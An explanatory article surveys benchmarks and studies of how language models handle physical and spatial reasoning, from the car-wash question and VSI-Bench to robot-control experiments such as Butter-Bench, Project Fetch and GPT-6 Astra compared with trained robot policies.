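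*IntPhys 2* (2025) adapts a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that shouldn't be possible. The model has to tell videos of impossible events from videos of possible ones. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and be gone when the screen lifts. The videos test four principles: hidden objects still exist, objects don't change their properties spontaneously, they move along continuous paths, and they don't pass through each other.

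SimpleBench is a text-only test. In one public example, someone drops ice cubes into a frying pan minute by minute while an egg fries, and the question is how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. Adding up the cubes gives 20, but the realistic answer is zero because ice melts in a hot pan. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and every model answers each question five times.

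*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tests improvisation with over 1,600 problems that call for unusual uses of objects, such as reheating pizza in a hotel room that has an iron but no oven. People did well on familiar tasks but badly on those requiring specialist knowledge they lacked. The language models of the time attempted a wider range of problems but proposed steps that were physically impossible.

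The table gives scores for the four benchmarks that have a simple scale. The VSI-Bench model scores come from Wizwand's *Visual Spatial Intelligence on VSI*, a collection of published results, and the ERQA score comes from FlagEval, an evaluation project of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

| Benchmark | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 79.2% | 63.3% (ACE-Brain-0-8B) and 47.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), March 2026 |
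| ERQA | None in FlagEval's comparison | 66.0% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| IntPhys 2 | Near-perfect | Most at chance, 50%, in 2025 |
| SimpleBench | 83.7% | 81.9% (Claude Fable), 2026 |

The visual scores are for older models, so they don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 would do on the same questions. But in June 2026, Wizwand's VSI-Bench list still ranked people first.

Models do much better on some kinds of question than on others, which the averages don't show. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?*, combined nearly 20 datasets and found models competent at basic perception but weak at spatial understanding and planning. In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-5 came first or close to first on every VSI-Bench measure but was worse than people at working out how a scene looks from another viewpoint.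 A robot needs this skill when its camera is on its wrist and the person instructing it is across the table.

The cause of the weak scores is less clear. *Thinking in Space* attributed them mainly to spatial reasoning rather than to vision or language, but it relied on the models' explanations of their own answers, which may not reflect how they reached them. *PhysBench* (2025), which tested 75 vision-language models, found good common sense but poor understanding of physical phenomena. Connecting GPT-4o to specialised vision models improved its result by 18.4%. This suggests that some of the errors came from faulty perception, and a robot's developers could fix those without a more capable general model.

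Scores on SimpleBench have risen much faster, without the models being put in robots. On its November 2025 leaderboard, GPT-4o scored 17.8%, barely more than the 16.7% expected from guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the leaderboard from 8 September, lists Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and Astra at 83.6%, although Tabbit labels the figures unverified. The human baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, sampling error alone is about ±5 percentage points, so the leading models are roughly level with these nine people.

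### The car-wash question

In early 2026, many models got a much simpler question wrong: should someone who wants to wash a car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon, whose author had tried it on four chatbots. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

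Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* tested the question more systematically for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. In a single run, 42 of the 53 models wrongly said to walk. Over ten runs per model, only five models were right every time, GPT-5 was right seven times, and GPT-5.2 was never right. People were less reliable than jokes about the test implied, with 71.5% of 10,000 respondents correctly choosing to drive.

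The five reliable models included Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model that scores well below GPT-5.2 on most tests. A right answer didn't always show understanding. Perplexity's Sonar first correctly recommended driving, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten repeat runs, it made the same argument but wrongly concluded that the person should walk.

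*The Model Says Walk* (2026) investigated the error by varying the distance and comparing the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. For the coffee shop, a model should prefer walking when the distance is short and driving when it is long. For the car wash, it should prefer driving regardless of distance. Yet all seven models' preferences changed with distance, following nearly the same curve as for the coffee shop but shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. The models apparently weighed the errand against the distance, when the errand alone should have decided the answer. When the researchers hid the distance, every model moved towards driving.

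The text around a question also affects whether a model answers correctly. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 20 trials when its only instruction was a short template for structured reasoning. When the same template was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model was right in six of 20 trials with one prompt and in none with the other.

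Newer models do better, especially if they reason before answering. In May, Horrocks tried a version of the question on a range of chatbots for *The Carwash Test, Part II* (2026). With their thinking mode off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With it on, all but 5.4 passed. Claude Opus 4.7 passed too. But Horrocks ran each configuration only once, and 21 of the 51 runs failed.

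A larger test suggests that the weakness extends beyond one question. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but include numbers that can prompt a model to start calculating. One request involves carrying water in a slotted spoon, and another involves lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. A model passes only if it identifies the problem and declines to produce a plan. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight models passed less than 30% of the time. The researchers kept the questions that a strong model had failed during development, so these rates are a poor guide to how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

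Opus 4.7 scored higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which scored 44.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues conclude that resistance to these traps correlates closely with general reasoning ability. The carry-over hypothesis predicts this for the understanding part of a task.

Missing knowledge also wasn't the main cause of the failures. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, went along with 86.2% of the requests it had explicitly recognised as impossible. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact without the task, models often answered correctly, and a short additional instruction prevented many of the errors. A household robot gets most of its instructions as tasks, so it needs to apply its knowledge when given a task, which these models often failed to do.

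### Whether physical scores rise with text scores

If models that do well on text also do well on physical questions, that would be some support for the carry-over hypothesis. The simplest check is a *rank correlation*, which compares the order of the models on two tests. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The result is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, FlagEval gives scores for ten models on ERQA and ERQA+, its own harder version of that test. Two models have the same rank on both and eight move by one place, so Σd² = 8 and ρ ≈ 0.95.

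Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for all pairs from a set of more than a dozen benchmarks. The median was 0.73 across all pairs and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as a mathematics test and a coding test. However, none of the categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other") was for spatial or physical questions.

*Principal component analysis* summarises many such correlations at once. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores, choosing the weights so that the totals differ as much as possible between models. This weighted total is the first component. If every benchmark puts the models in much the same order, the first component accounts for most of the differences in the table. If the benchmarks are unrelated, it accounts for little more than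 any one of them would. In the simplest case, where p benchmarks on a common scale all have the same correlation r with each other,

first component's share of the variance = r + (1 − r)/p.

With ten benchmarks, the common factor's share of the variance is 55% if r = 0.5 and 10% if r = 0. The common factor is another way to describe the correlations, so finding one adds no evidence about what causes them.

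Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis from around the release of Gemini 3, found that the first principal component explained about half the variance in scores on benchmarks created in 2023 or later. Every benchmark had a positive weight on this component. SimpleBench's weight was 0.27, close to the 0.30 of GPQA Diamond, a science test, so everyday reasoning in words seems to go along with academic performance.

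Visual tests fit the pattern less well. The analysis included VideoMME, a set of questions about videos, and VPCT, in which a model predicts from a picture of ramps where a ball will end up. Neither is among the 12 benchmarks that make up 80% of the first component's weight. Both have negative weights in the second component (−0.35 and −0.28), while tests of operating a computer have positive ones. Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were Anthropic's, which at the time were strong at computer tasks and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Visual skill could thus lag behind other skills when a developer concentrated on something else. However, the second component was only borderline significant, and the analysts had to fill in many missing scores from similar models.

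Other studies of a common factor provide less evidence about physical skill. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* found a strong common factor among 591 models, but its 12 tests covered reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares such factors with the one psychologists find in human test scores, and points out that psychologists in that tradition use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A set of models could therefore have a strong common factor even if all of them were bad at judging distances. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that an index like Epoch AI's measures the tendency to score well on the available benchmarks, which gives a distorted picture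 of capability. If most of the benchmarks are text-based, the factor will mainly reflect text-based performance.

A high correlation between text and spatial scores could also arise without any carry-over, because developers keep improving both. Suppose the two kinds of score rise by ten points a year for entirely separate reasons, and each also varies between models by an independent amount with a standard deviation of five points. If models are released evenly over Y years, release dates contribute a variance of T = (10Y)²/12 to each score, and

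correlation = T / (T + 25).

Over four years of releases the correlation is 0.84, even though improving one ability does not improve the other. Over six months it is 0.08. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures, since most models will rank in the same order on benchmarks with results from 2019 to 2025. A high correlation would show that a model's text scores predict its spatial score well, but not that improving its text ability would improve its spatial reasoning, or that its spatial score is close to a person's.

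Epoch AI describes two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers invest in improving each one because customers want them all. Its analysts take the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world. The same two explanations apply to physical reasoning, and comparing models of about the same age helps more to tell them apart than correlations across many years.

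Some of these comparisons suggest a shared ability. On ERQA, GPT-5 scored 59.3%, GPT-5 Mini 53.8% and GPT-5 Nano 45.8%. The gaps were wider on ERQA+, where they scored 45.0%, 35.8% and 19.3%. All three models come from the same developer and generation, so release date can't explain the differences. The simplest explanation is that a more capable model is better at these questions, though OpenAI may also have given the larger models more visual training.

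Results on VSI-Bench suggest the opposite. In Wizwand's March list, the two-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 53.9%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 47.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 47%. The top model, ACE-Brain-0-8B, is also small, but its developers built it for robotics. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 11.6 points on this test but trails it by 15.5 on ERQA. The order should not reverse if both tests measure one physical ability that comes with general capability. Targeted training on spatial data is a likely explanation. If so, developers can raise at least some of these scores without a larger general model.

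More training in step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared several open models trained for such reasoning with the base model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 13 spatial benchmarks and found no general improvement. Developers had mostly evaluated the reasoning models on tests heavy in mathematics. Comparing trained models with a base model is better evidence of the training's effect than a correlation, but this comparison covers only small models. On SpatialViz-Bench, where people score about 82% and models far less, Epoch AI reports that step-by-step prompting helps most closed models and makes many open ones worse. Perhaps reasoning helps with spatial questions only once a model perceives the scene well enough.

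General capability therefore seems to help with physical questions, most clearly with written questions. Specific training can matter more for questions about where things are in a room.

### Contamination, guessing and acting

A model may have seen a test, or discussions of it, during training. This seems likely for the car-wash question. IBM research scientist Marina Danilevsky says in the company's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* that the challenge no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit. When Opper later put the question to several models, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which can search the web, gave the right answer and cited write-ups of the car-wash test to explain why other models get it wrong.

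Success on the famous car wash question also doesn't reliably predict success on new ones. Opus 4.7 passed Horrocks's test, while GPT-5.5 passed only with thinking turned on. But on SaliTrap's missing-prerequisite questions, probably the closest category to the car wash question, GPT-5.5 avoided the trap in 52.8% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 30.3%. New questions solve this problem, but only until people post them online.

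A model can also answer some questions from general knowledge, such as that doors are usually about two metres high, without using the image or video. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* suggests that GPT-5's good estimates of size probably reflect what it learned in training about typical objects. This knowledge is useful to a robot in an ordinary kitchen, but it doesn't help with an unusually low doorway. Researchers can measure the effect by hiding the video and seeing how far the score falls.

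Small differences in score would be hard to interpret even without these problems. LLM Stats lists GPT-5 at 65.7% on ERQA, while FlagEval measured 59.3%. This 6.4-point difference is almost as large as the one FlagEval found between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The most serious limit of these tests for robotics is that answering questions is only a small part of what a robot has to do. Claude Haiku 5.5 could behave well in written scenarios and still bring a toddler a knife in simulation. Models can also fail at movement, as they mostly did in Anthropic's tests when they had to control a robot's joints. A benchmark question also makes it clear that there is a problem to solve, and usually lists the possible answers. A robot carrying a pan across a kitchen has to notice without prompting, and in time to stop, that a child on the floor has changed what it should do.

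## Language models in control of robots

In *Claude plays robotics* (Anthropic, July 2026), Berman and colleagues gave twelve models from five developers control of several robots and varied how much of the movement each model had to produce itself. This variation is the study's main strength, because a single success rate can't distinguish failures caused by bad decisions from those caused by clumsy movements.

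### Robot bodies and interfaces

The easiest bodies were simple simulations: a pendulum to balance upright, a one-legged hopper, and TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game in which flippers keep a ball in the air. The researchers invented TwinFlipper because pendulums and hoppers are so common in training text that a model might just reproduce a known solution. The harder bodies were a four-legged robot (the Unitree Go2), a humanoid (the Unitree G1), and an arm that did kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. These were also simulated, but the researchers tried some models on a real Go2 as well.

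Models controlled the robots through four kinds of interface:

| Interface | What the model supplies | Results on the harder bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Each torque or hand movement | 0 to 5.5% success on arm tasks |
| Written controller | A Python program that runs on its own | The best programs balance the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds |
| Trained controller | The reward, network and schedule for trial-and-error training | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview train the best ones |
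| Pretrained policy | Speeds, instructions or corrections | Simple navigation works, and arm success is far above direct control |

The researchers rescaled the scores and averaged them into a composite, leaving out the navigation tests. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest composite, 0.115, and Mythos Preview the highest, 0.389. The composite averages quantities as different as the airtime of a pinball and the share of kitchen tasks completed, so 0.389 doesn't mean that Mythos Preview completed 39% of the tasks. A different mix of tasks would also change the gap between the two models.

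Anthropic was testing its own products against its competitors'. It used the same prompts for every model, but ran Claude through its own software kit and the others through an intermediary service. This makes the rankings between companies less trustworthy than the comparisons between successive Claude models. However, some results do not favor Claude. For example, GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a good TwinFlipper policy.

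### When the model makes the movements

In the direct arm tests, the model chose how the hand should move and turn and whether the gripper should close. After each movement it received new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors. It never received the objects' coordinates, so it had to work out their positions from the images. Each model made 200 attempts, five at each of 40 tasks. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes (5.5%). Many models never succeeded.

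An attempt has roughly five stages: finding the object, reaching it, aligning the gripper, grasping the object, and carrying it to its place. If the stages were equally hard and independent, a robot that completed 5.5% of attempts would be succeeding at each stage 56% of the time, and completing 90% would take 98% success at each stage. Newer models got further before failing. Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the right object more often than Opus 4 and 4.1. But Mythos Preview completed more tasks than Opus 4.6 despite touching and grasping objects less often, because it made fewer mistakes that needed correcting. Contact with the object is therefore an unreliable measure of progress towards finishing the task.

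Legged robots were harder to control. Opus 4.6 could keep the Go2 balanced by setting its motors directly but couldn't get it to stand up. The humanoid was harder still. No model could get it to stand up, although later Claude models were somewhat better at balancing it once it was upright. The researchers reset the simulation between balancing attempts, and only a few models ever balanced a robot robustly on the first attempt.

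The toy tasks show that much of the improvement came from later models changing their approach after a failure. On their first attempts, Opus 4 and 4.1 did slightly better on average than most later models, but the later models pulled ahead on subsequent attempts. Changing approach helps when a failed attempt does no harm, as in a simulator, but it can't undo physical damage, such as a glass that a robot has dropped and broken.

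### The speed gap

At 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, against the 83 that a legged robot needs, the models were 200 to 400 times too slow for real-time control. They left 2.5 to 5 seconds between commands, and a falling robot can't wait that long. For a stiff body whose centre of mass is at height h above its feet, a small initial lean θ₀ grows roughly as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h)),

where g is the acceleration of gravity. With h = 0.6 metres, a lean of one degree becomes 45 degrees in about 1.1 seconds. A robot under direct control would be on the floor before the model's second command.

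Pausing the simulation removed this problem from the tests of legged robots, but a real robot can't be paused mid-fall. If models became twice as fast every year, closing the gap would take eight or nine years, but developers don't have to wait. A written controller or a pretrained policy can run at full speed while the model makes slower decisions, such as where to go next.

The arm has a fixed base and holds its position between commands, so the researchers let its simulation keep running. Delays then mostly make the task take longer, provided that nothing else in the scene is moving. Much of that extra time can be avoided. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test by the research group Robocurve in which new control software let Astra send several commands without waiting for another reply, among other changes. With the same model, the median time to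 stand three bottles upright fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and successes rose from five in ten attempts to all ten.

### When a trained policy makes the movements

For navigation, the model steered the simulated Go2 using a pretrained walking policy and occasionally received an image from the forward camera. The eleven tasks ranged from walking to a table marked with a blue X to exploring an area and answering questions about its layout from memory. Mythos Preview scored 54.1 out of 100 and Opus 4.6 scored 40.4, each in its best setting.

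The Claude models improved in two jumps, from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 and from Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview. Between those jumps, some scores rose while others fell, which was not visible in the average. Opus 4.7 was 24 points better than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but it scored only 3% when invisible walls blocked the direct path, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

In one task, the model had no camera and had to write out every command in advance from a map of an L-shaped hallway. Models generally did badly at first but improved after practice runs on the same hallway. Mythos Preview improved after just one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. The researchers conclude that the models were learning a particular sequence of commands and are not yet general planners.

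For the kitchen tasks, the team paired each language model with MolmoAct, a VLA trained to move the arm. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept it, adjust it or replace it. This raised success far above direct control. Yet every pair did worse than MolmoAct on its own. Simple arithmetic explains how an intelligent supervisor can do harm. Let p be the policy's success rate alone, h the share of its successes that the supervisor spoils, and r the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues. Then

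success with supervision = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r.

In an invented example, a supervisor turns 20% of a policy's successes into failures (h = 0.2) and 30% of its failures into successes (r = 0.3). A policy that succeeds 90% of the time drops to 75% under this supervisor, because it has far more successes than failures. A policy that always fails rises from 0% to 30%.

Berman and colleagues tested the second situation with three new tasks on which MolmoAct never succeeded (p = 0), so supervision could only help or make no difference. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did slightly better than the policy alone, and only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. Each model had only 36 attempts. In a home, where only some tasks are familiar to the policy, the gain would depend on how well the supervisor could tell which ones.

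Language models have become better at judging when to leave the robot policy MolmoAct alone, but not steadily. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's movements about as often when it was failing as when it was competent. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 deferred to it much less on the new tasks. But on the familiar tasks, Mythos Preview, which had the highest composite score, overrode good movements too often and did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

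A general model can also call on ready-made skills without any trained policy in between. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech in which GPT-6 Astra chooses among five skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer, and specifies where to use them. Ordinary software on a laptop works out the arm's path. In a kitchen it had never seen, the humanoid threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer it had to find first. If a grasp failed, it tried another grip or moved its feet before passing the problem back to Astra. The researchers have shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and the robot stands still while Astra computes.

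In HomeBody, the language model puts the steps in order, which the roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* considers the easy part. Someone still has to build the skills that carry out the steps.

### What holds the models back

When a language model controls a robot directly, failures could come from poor vision, planning or control of the hand. Berman and colleagues tried to separate these causes by giving the models different kinds of help and seeing what changed.

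The most effective help for the arm was a cursor, a small red X on the gripper camera's image. The model could move the X to any point and get the name and distance of the object there. On ten of the kitchen tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's successes from 3 of 50 attempts to 16 of 50, though about two-thirds of attempts still failed. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The hand, the interface and the model were unchanged, so many of the earlier failures must have come from a lack of precise information about where objects were. A real robot would have to get this information from a depth camera and object-recognition software, which make errors.

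For navigation, a compass that gave the robot's heading in degrees raised every model's score in every setting tested. Pictures with similar information helped much less. Depth maps and colored outlines of objects made almost no difference to the arm tasks, perhaps because a model still has to extract the one relevant distance from a whole image. A camera behind and above the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points and Opus 4.7's by 5.8, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

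The researchers also replaced the camera images with detailed written descriptions. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, so they were getting less from the images than the text contained. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the descriptions. Newer models are thus clearly better at reading a scene from pixels, which is one component of physical performance.

More reasoning mostly didn't help. On the toy tasks, newer models did worse with a larger reasoning budget, possibly because they overcomplicated simple problems. In the tests of standing and balancing, only GPT-5.4 benefited significantly. In navigation, Mythos Preview scored 54.1 at its highest setting and 40.2 at its lowest adaptive one, but almost every model did unusually badly at that low setting. Extra reasoning allowed several chatbots to get the car-wash question right, so its small effect on robot control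 counts against the carry-over hypothesis. Varying a model's reasoning budget is also a cleaner test than comparing two models, because nothing else changes.

The models also didn't build up much understanding over a long attempt. When the researchers deleted everything except the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve, performance on the arm tasks sometimes rose, and it fell significantly only for Opus 4.6. The models were adapting to the last few movements. This would explain some of the trouble with navigation, where the robot has to remember movements it made long before.

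Similar failures occurred on the real Go2, though the team ran too few trials there to give success rates. Grok 4.1 Fast steered towards the reflection of the marked table in a glass door until someone stopped the robot. Opus 4.6, which had a mark at the centre of its camera image, reasoned that a trash can was out of the way because it lay to the left of the mark. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. No model completed a lap of the office corridors.

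Some gaps in knowledge are easier to fill. In RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark that the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 covers in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to hold it by the handles, the model lifted the pot with both arms. The arms could already make the movement, but the model needed to know how people hold pots, and it very likely had that knowledge in words.

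### Project Fetch

Anthropic has also tested language models for a different use, setting up and programming a robot. In August 2025 it randomly split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and asked each team to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. According to *Project Fetch* (2025), the teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to its camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances) and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to program it to find and retrieve the ball by itself.

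The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the hardware. The other team believed incorrect advice from the internet, dismissed the easiest method and still had no connection at lunchtime. It connected only after the organisers gave it a hint. But the team without Claude was quicker at writing a steering program and plotting the robot's position. With only one team in each condition, the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to Claude rather than to the people.

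Before the 2025 experiment, Opus 4.1 working alone had failed even to connect to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in a second *Project Fetch* report, gave the programming tasks to Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both teams had finished, the totals were:

| | Time | Compared with Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 37.7 times as long |
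| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 18.9 times as long |
| Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | |

Opus 4.7 was about twenty times as fast as the better human team, but it still didn't fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to get it there. In 2025 the team with Claude had written a program that failed at the same step, and the other team had not got that far. People using the controller had fetched the ball, after some practice, by watching where it rolled and correcting the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, so the robot was capable of the task.

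The robot dog came with its own walking controller, and the tasks that Opus 4.7 finished so quickly consisted of finding the right software, reading sensor data and writing code. These tasks tested text-based performance, and the ball was the only test of physical competence. Still, people who program for a living needed most of a day to connect to the unfamiliar hardware, and a developer who can skip that step will build robots faster. Ilie and colleagues add that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and they credit general scaling. If they are right, this is direct evidence that general gains carry over to the programming part of the work, though nobody outside the company can check what went into the training.

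### Butter-Bench

Situational reasoning is easier to study if the robot hardly has to move anything. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at the AI testing company Andon Labs, 2025) used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray but no arms. Software on the robot mapped the space, avoided obstacles and drove to chosen points on the map. The language model decided where to go, took photographs and exchanged messages with people in the office. The overall job was delivering butter, and the researchers also split this job into five smaller tasks. Each model tried every task five times. For comparison, three people who didn't know the layout steered the robot remotely with the same tools.

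| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Identify the bag likely to hold butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in legs of at most 4 metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
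| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Each task had five trials, so one success changes a task's score by 20 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 12 successes and Opus 4.1 had 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the models and people is far too large to explain that way.

The two social tasks had the worst results. In one, the recipient had moved, and none of the six models asked where to find that person or looked elsewhere. In the waiting task, Grok 4 announced the delivery and began docking at its charger six seconds later. But the instructions said that the office was very busy and that the robot should ask only necessary questions. A model that followed this too literally would do badly on both tasks. People passed the waiting task only 67% of the time, so the messaging system probably caused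 part of the difficulty.

Other failures resembled those of the robot dog. Opus 4.1 correctly suspected that a paper bag held the butter, but it turned to get a better view, turned back too far and lost sight of the packages. It scored 60% on the route to the kitchen, which the researchers attributed to luck. It kept choosing points in a straight line through the walls, and its failed attempts happened to carry the robot around the corner. In another incident, a model that had been told about its wheels approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove over the edge.

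Sharrock and colleagues also tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a version of Gemini that Google trained further for reasoning about physical settings. It averaged 27%, compared with 40% for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. They infer that this training doesn't improve practical intelligence. However, Google hadn't disclosed which Gemini model it started from, and the response times suggested that it was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which weakens the comparison with Pro.

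Those models all date from 2025. Andon Labs' more recent Drone-Bench gives some idea of what has changed since. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes how Andon Labs divided an indoor drone task, finding and following a person, into five programming problems, and compared 15 models' solutions with those its own staff had built with the help of coding agents. Anthropic helped design the benchmark but had no access to it. By mid-2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the staff's solutions on four of the five problems. On the fifth, turning video of an office into a three-dimensional map, models reached only about 47% of the staff baseline. In a real flight, Fable 5 followed a person better than the staff's program did, but steered the drone into a wall where its map showed a doorway. Drone-Bench doesn't test anything like waiting for a colleague to take the butter, so it doesn't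 show whether newer models would do better at that.

### What later models gained

Later models improved most at connecting hardware, writing controllers, recovering from mistakes and judging when a trained policy is failing, all of which resemble programming or supervision. They improved less, and less predictably, at tracking the robot's location and handling objects precisely. Tests from November 2026 show the same pattern in much newer models.

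In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models wrote code to drive a simulated G1 humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model practised a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with only its notes and code from practice. Scores were out of 100 and included partial credit (Laurente-Ticong). GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1 and Fable 5.2 scored 57.5. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But none got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in the rack across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms without using its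 fingers.

These gains are hard to attribute to general capability alone. Developers may have added training on images, spatial tasks or robots between versions, and newer models score higher on nearly everything. Among models of the same age, higher general scores don't always go with better robot control. Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in OpenAI's own table, but it scored 17 points lower at controlling the humanoid.

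Even for the newest models, performance depends heavily on the body they control. Robots' Last Exam tests models on 16 workflows in simulated cafés, shops and laboratories, as the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới reports in *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. Fable 5.2 completed five workflows with free-floating grippers. When it and the eight other models had to control a simulated robot's arms and joints, none of them completed any. The workflows required the same planning in both cases, so the extra failures came from having to reach things within a real robot's limits.

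Precise handling may not lag for much longer. Playground, a company that ranks robot policies, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but that the leading policy's odds then rose 21-fold within three months. A rise that large can start from a very low base, since going from a 2% chance to a 30% chance is a 21-fold rise in odds. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots.

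## A general-purpose model compared with policies trained on robot data

A language model can outperform every other language model at robot control and still do worse than a policy trained on robot data. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches in October 2026. In more than 2,000 trials, they tested GPT-6 Astra on 164 tasks from five simulated benchmarks with existing scores for trained policies, on a new benchmark of awkward movements, and on a real two-armed robot.

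### How Astra controlled the robots

As in the microwave task, Astra looked at the images, chose a hand movement, let a conventional controller carry it out, and used the new images and the remaining error to choose the next movement. With two arms, the controller rejected a step for both if either arm couldn't make it. The software could give Astra a demonstration of the task before the first movement, and Astra could look up earlier images during an attempt. When Astra judged that it had finished a simulated task, it called a tool named Status, which checked the result against the simulator's criterion. If the result didn't meet it, Astra carried on until it succeeded or used up its budget.

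Much of the work consisted of corrections. For example, while Astra was inserting an HDMI plug, a rise in the vertical force showed that the plug was blocked. Astra corrected its position and resumed pushing once the force had dropped.

### Results on five benchmarks

| Benchmark | Type of task | Astra's attempts | Astra | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | One-armed household tasks with changes in lighting, camera angle, wording or layout | 400 | 83.5% | 83.9% (π0.5) |
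| RoboTwin 2.0 | Two-armed tasks in varied scenes | 500 | 76.0% | 66.8% (OpenWAM-α) |
| RoboDojo | Two-armed tasks that test memory, precision, long sequences and new instructions | 420 | 26.9% | 19.3% (DM0.5) |
| UniVTAC | Insertion and recognition by touch | 160 | 72.5% | 62.9% (FTP-1) |
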